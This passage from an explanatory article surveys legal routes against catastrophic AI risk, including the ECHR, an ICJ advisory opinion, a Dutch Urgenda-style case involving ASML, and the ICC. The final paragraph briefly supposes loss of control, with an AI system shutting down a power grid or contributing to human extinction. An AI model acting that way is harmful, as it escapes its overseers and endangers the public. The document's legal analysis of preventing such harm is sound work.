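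People would have particular trouble suing a foreign state over AI risk. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case that six young Portuguese had brought against Portugal and 32 other states over climate change. It held that the other states did not have jurisdiction over the applicants merely because those states' emissions affected them. A Portuguese resident therefore probably could not sue Britain in that court over an AI system built in London. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a broader view in 2017, when it advised that a state can be responsible for environmental harm that its activities cause abroad.

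An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice is probably the easiest international route, because the General Assembly can request one without the consent of the United States or China. The Assembly could ask what duties states have to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. The opinion would not bind states, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* says the court's climate opinion carries substantial legal, political and moral weight. National judges could give an AI opinion similar weight. However, the opinion could set back supporters of precaution if the court found no general duty.

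National courts can sometimes do more. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It relied on the rights to life and to private and family life, and used precaution to interpret them. The Netherlands is also home to ASML, the only company that builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Claimants could ask Dutch judges to require more oversight of that trade. Such a case would be much harder to win than *Urgenda*, because there the government had accepted the climate science and the judges could work from widely endorsed targets.

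Criminal law is of little help for now. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce of the Australian National University observes that the International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and that reckless AI development is not among the crimes it can try. He thinks states are unlikely, for political reasons, to add such a crime. He still thinks there are lessons in the court's arrangements for cross-border co-operation, because without co-operation a company forbidden to do risky work in one country could move it to another.

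The usual remedies are also poorly suited to loss of control. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the wrongful conduct, promise not to repeat it, and repair the damage. Compensation makes sense after an AI system has shut down a power grid, but would be useless after human extinction. An interim order made before the harm would be the most valuable remedy. But the International Court of Justice and the European Court generally reserve these orders for an imminent risk of irreparable harm, so they would probably refuse a request made while the danger was still uncertain.
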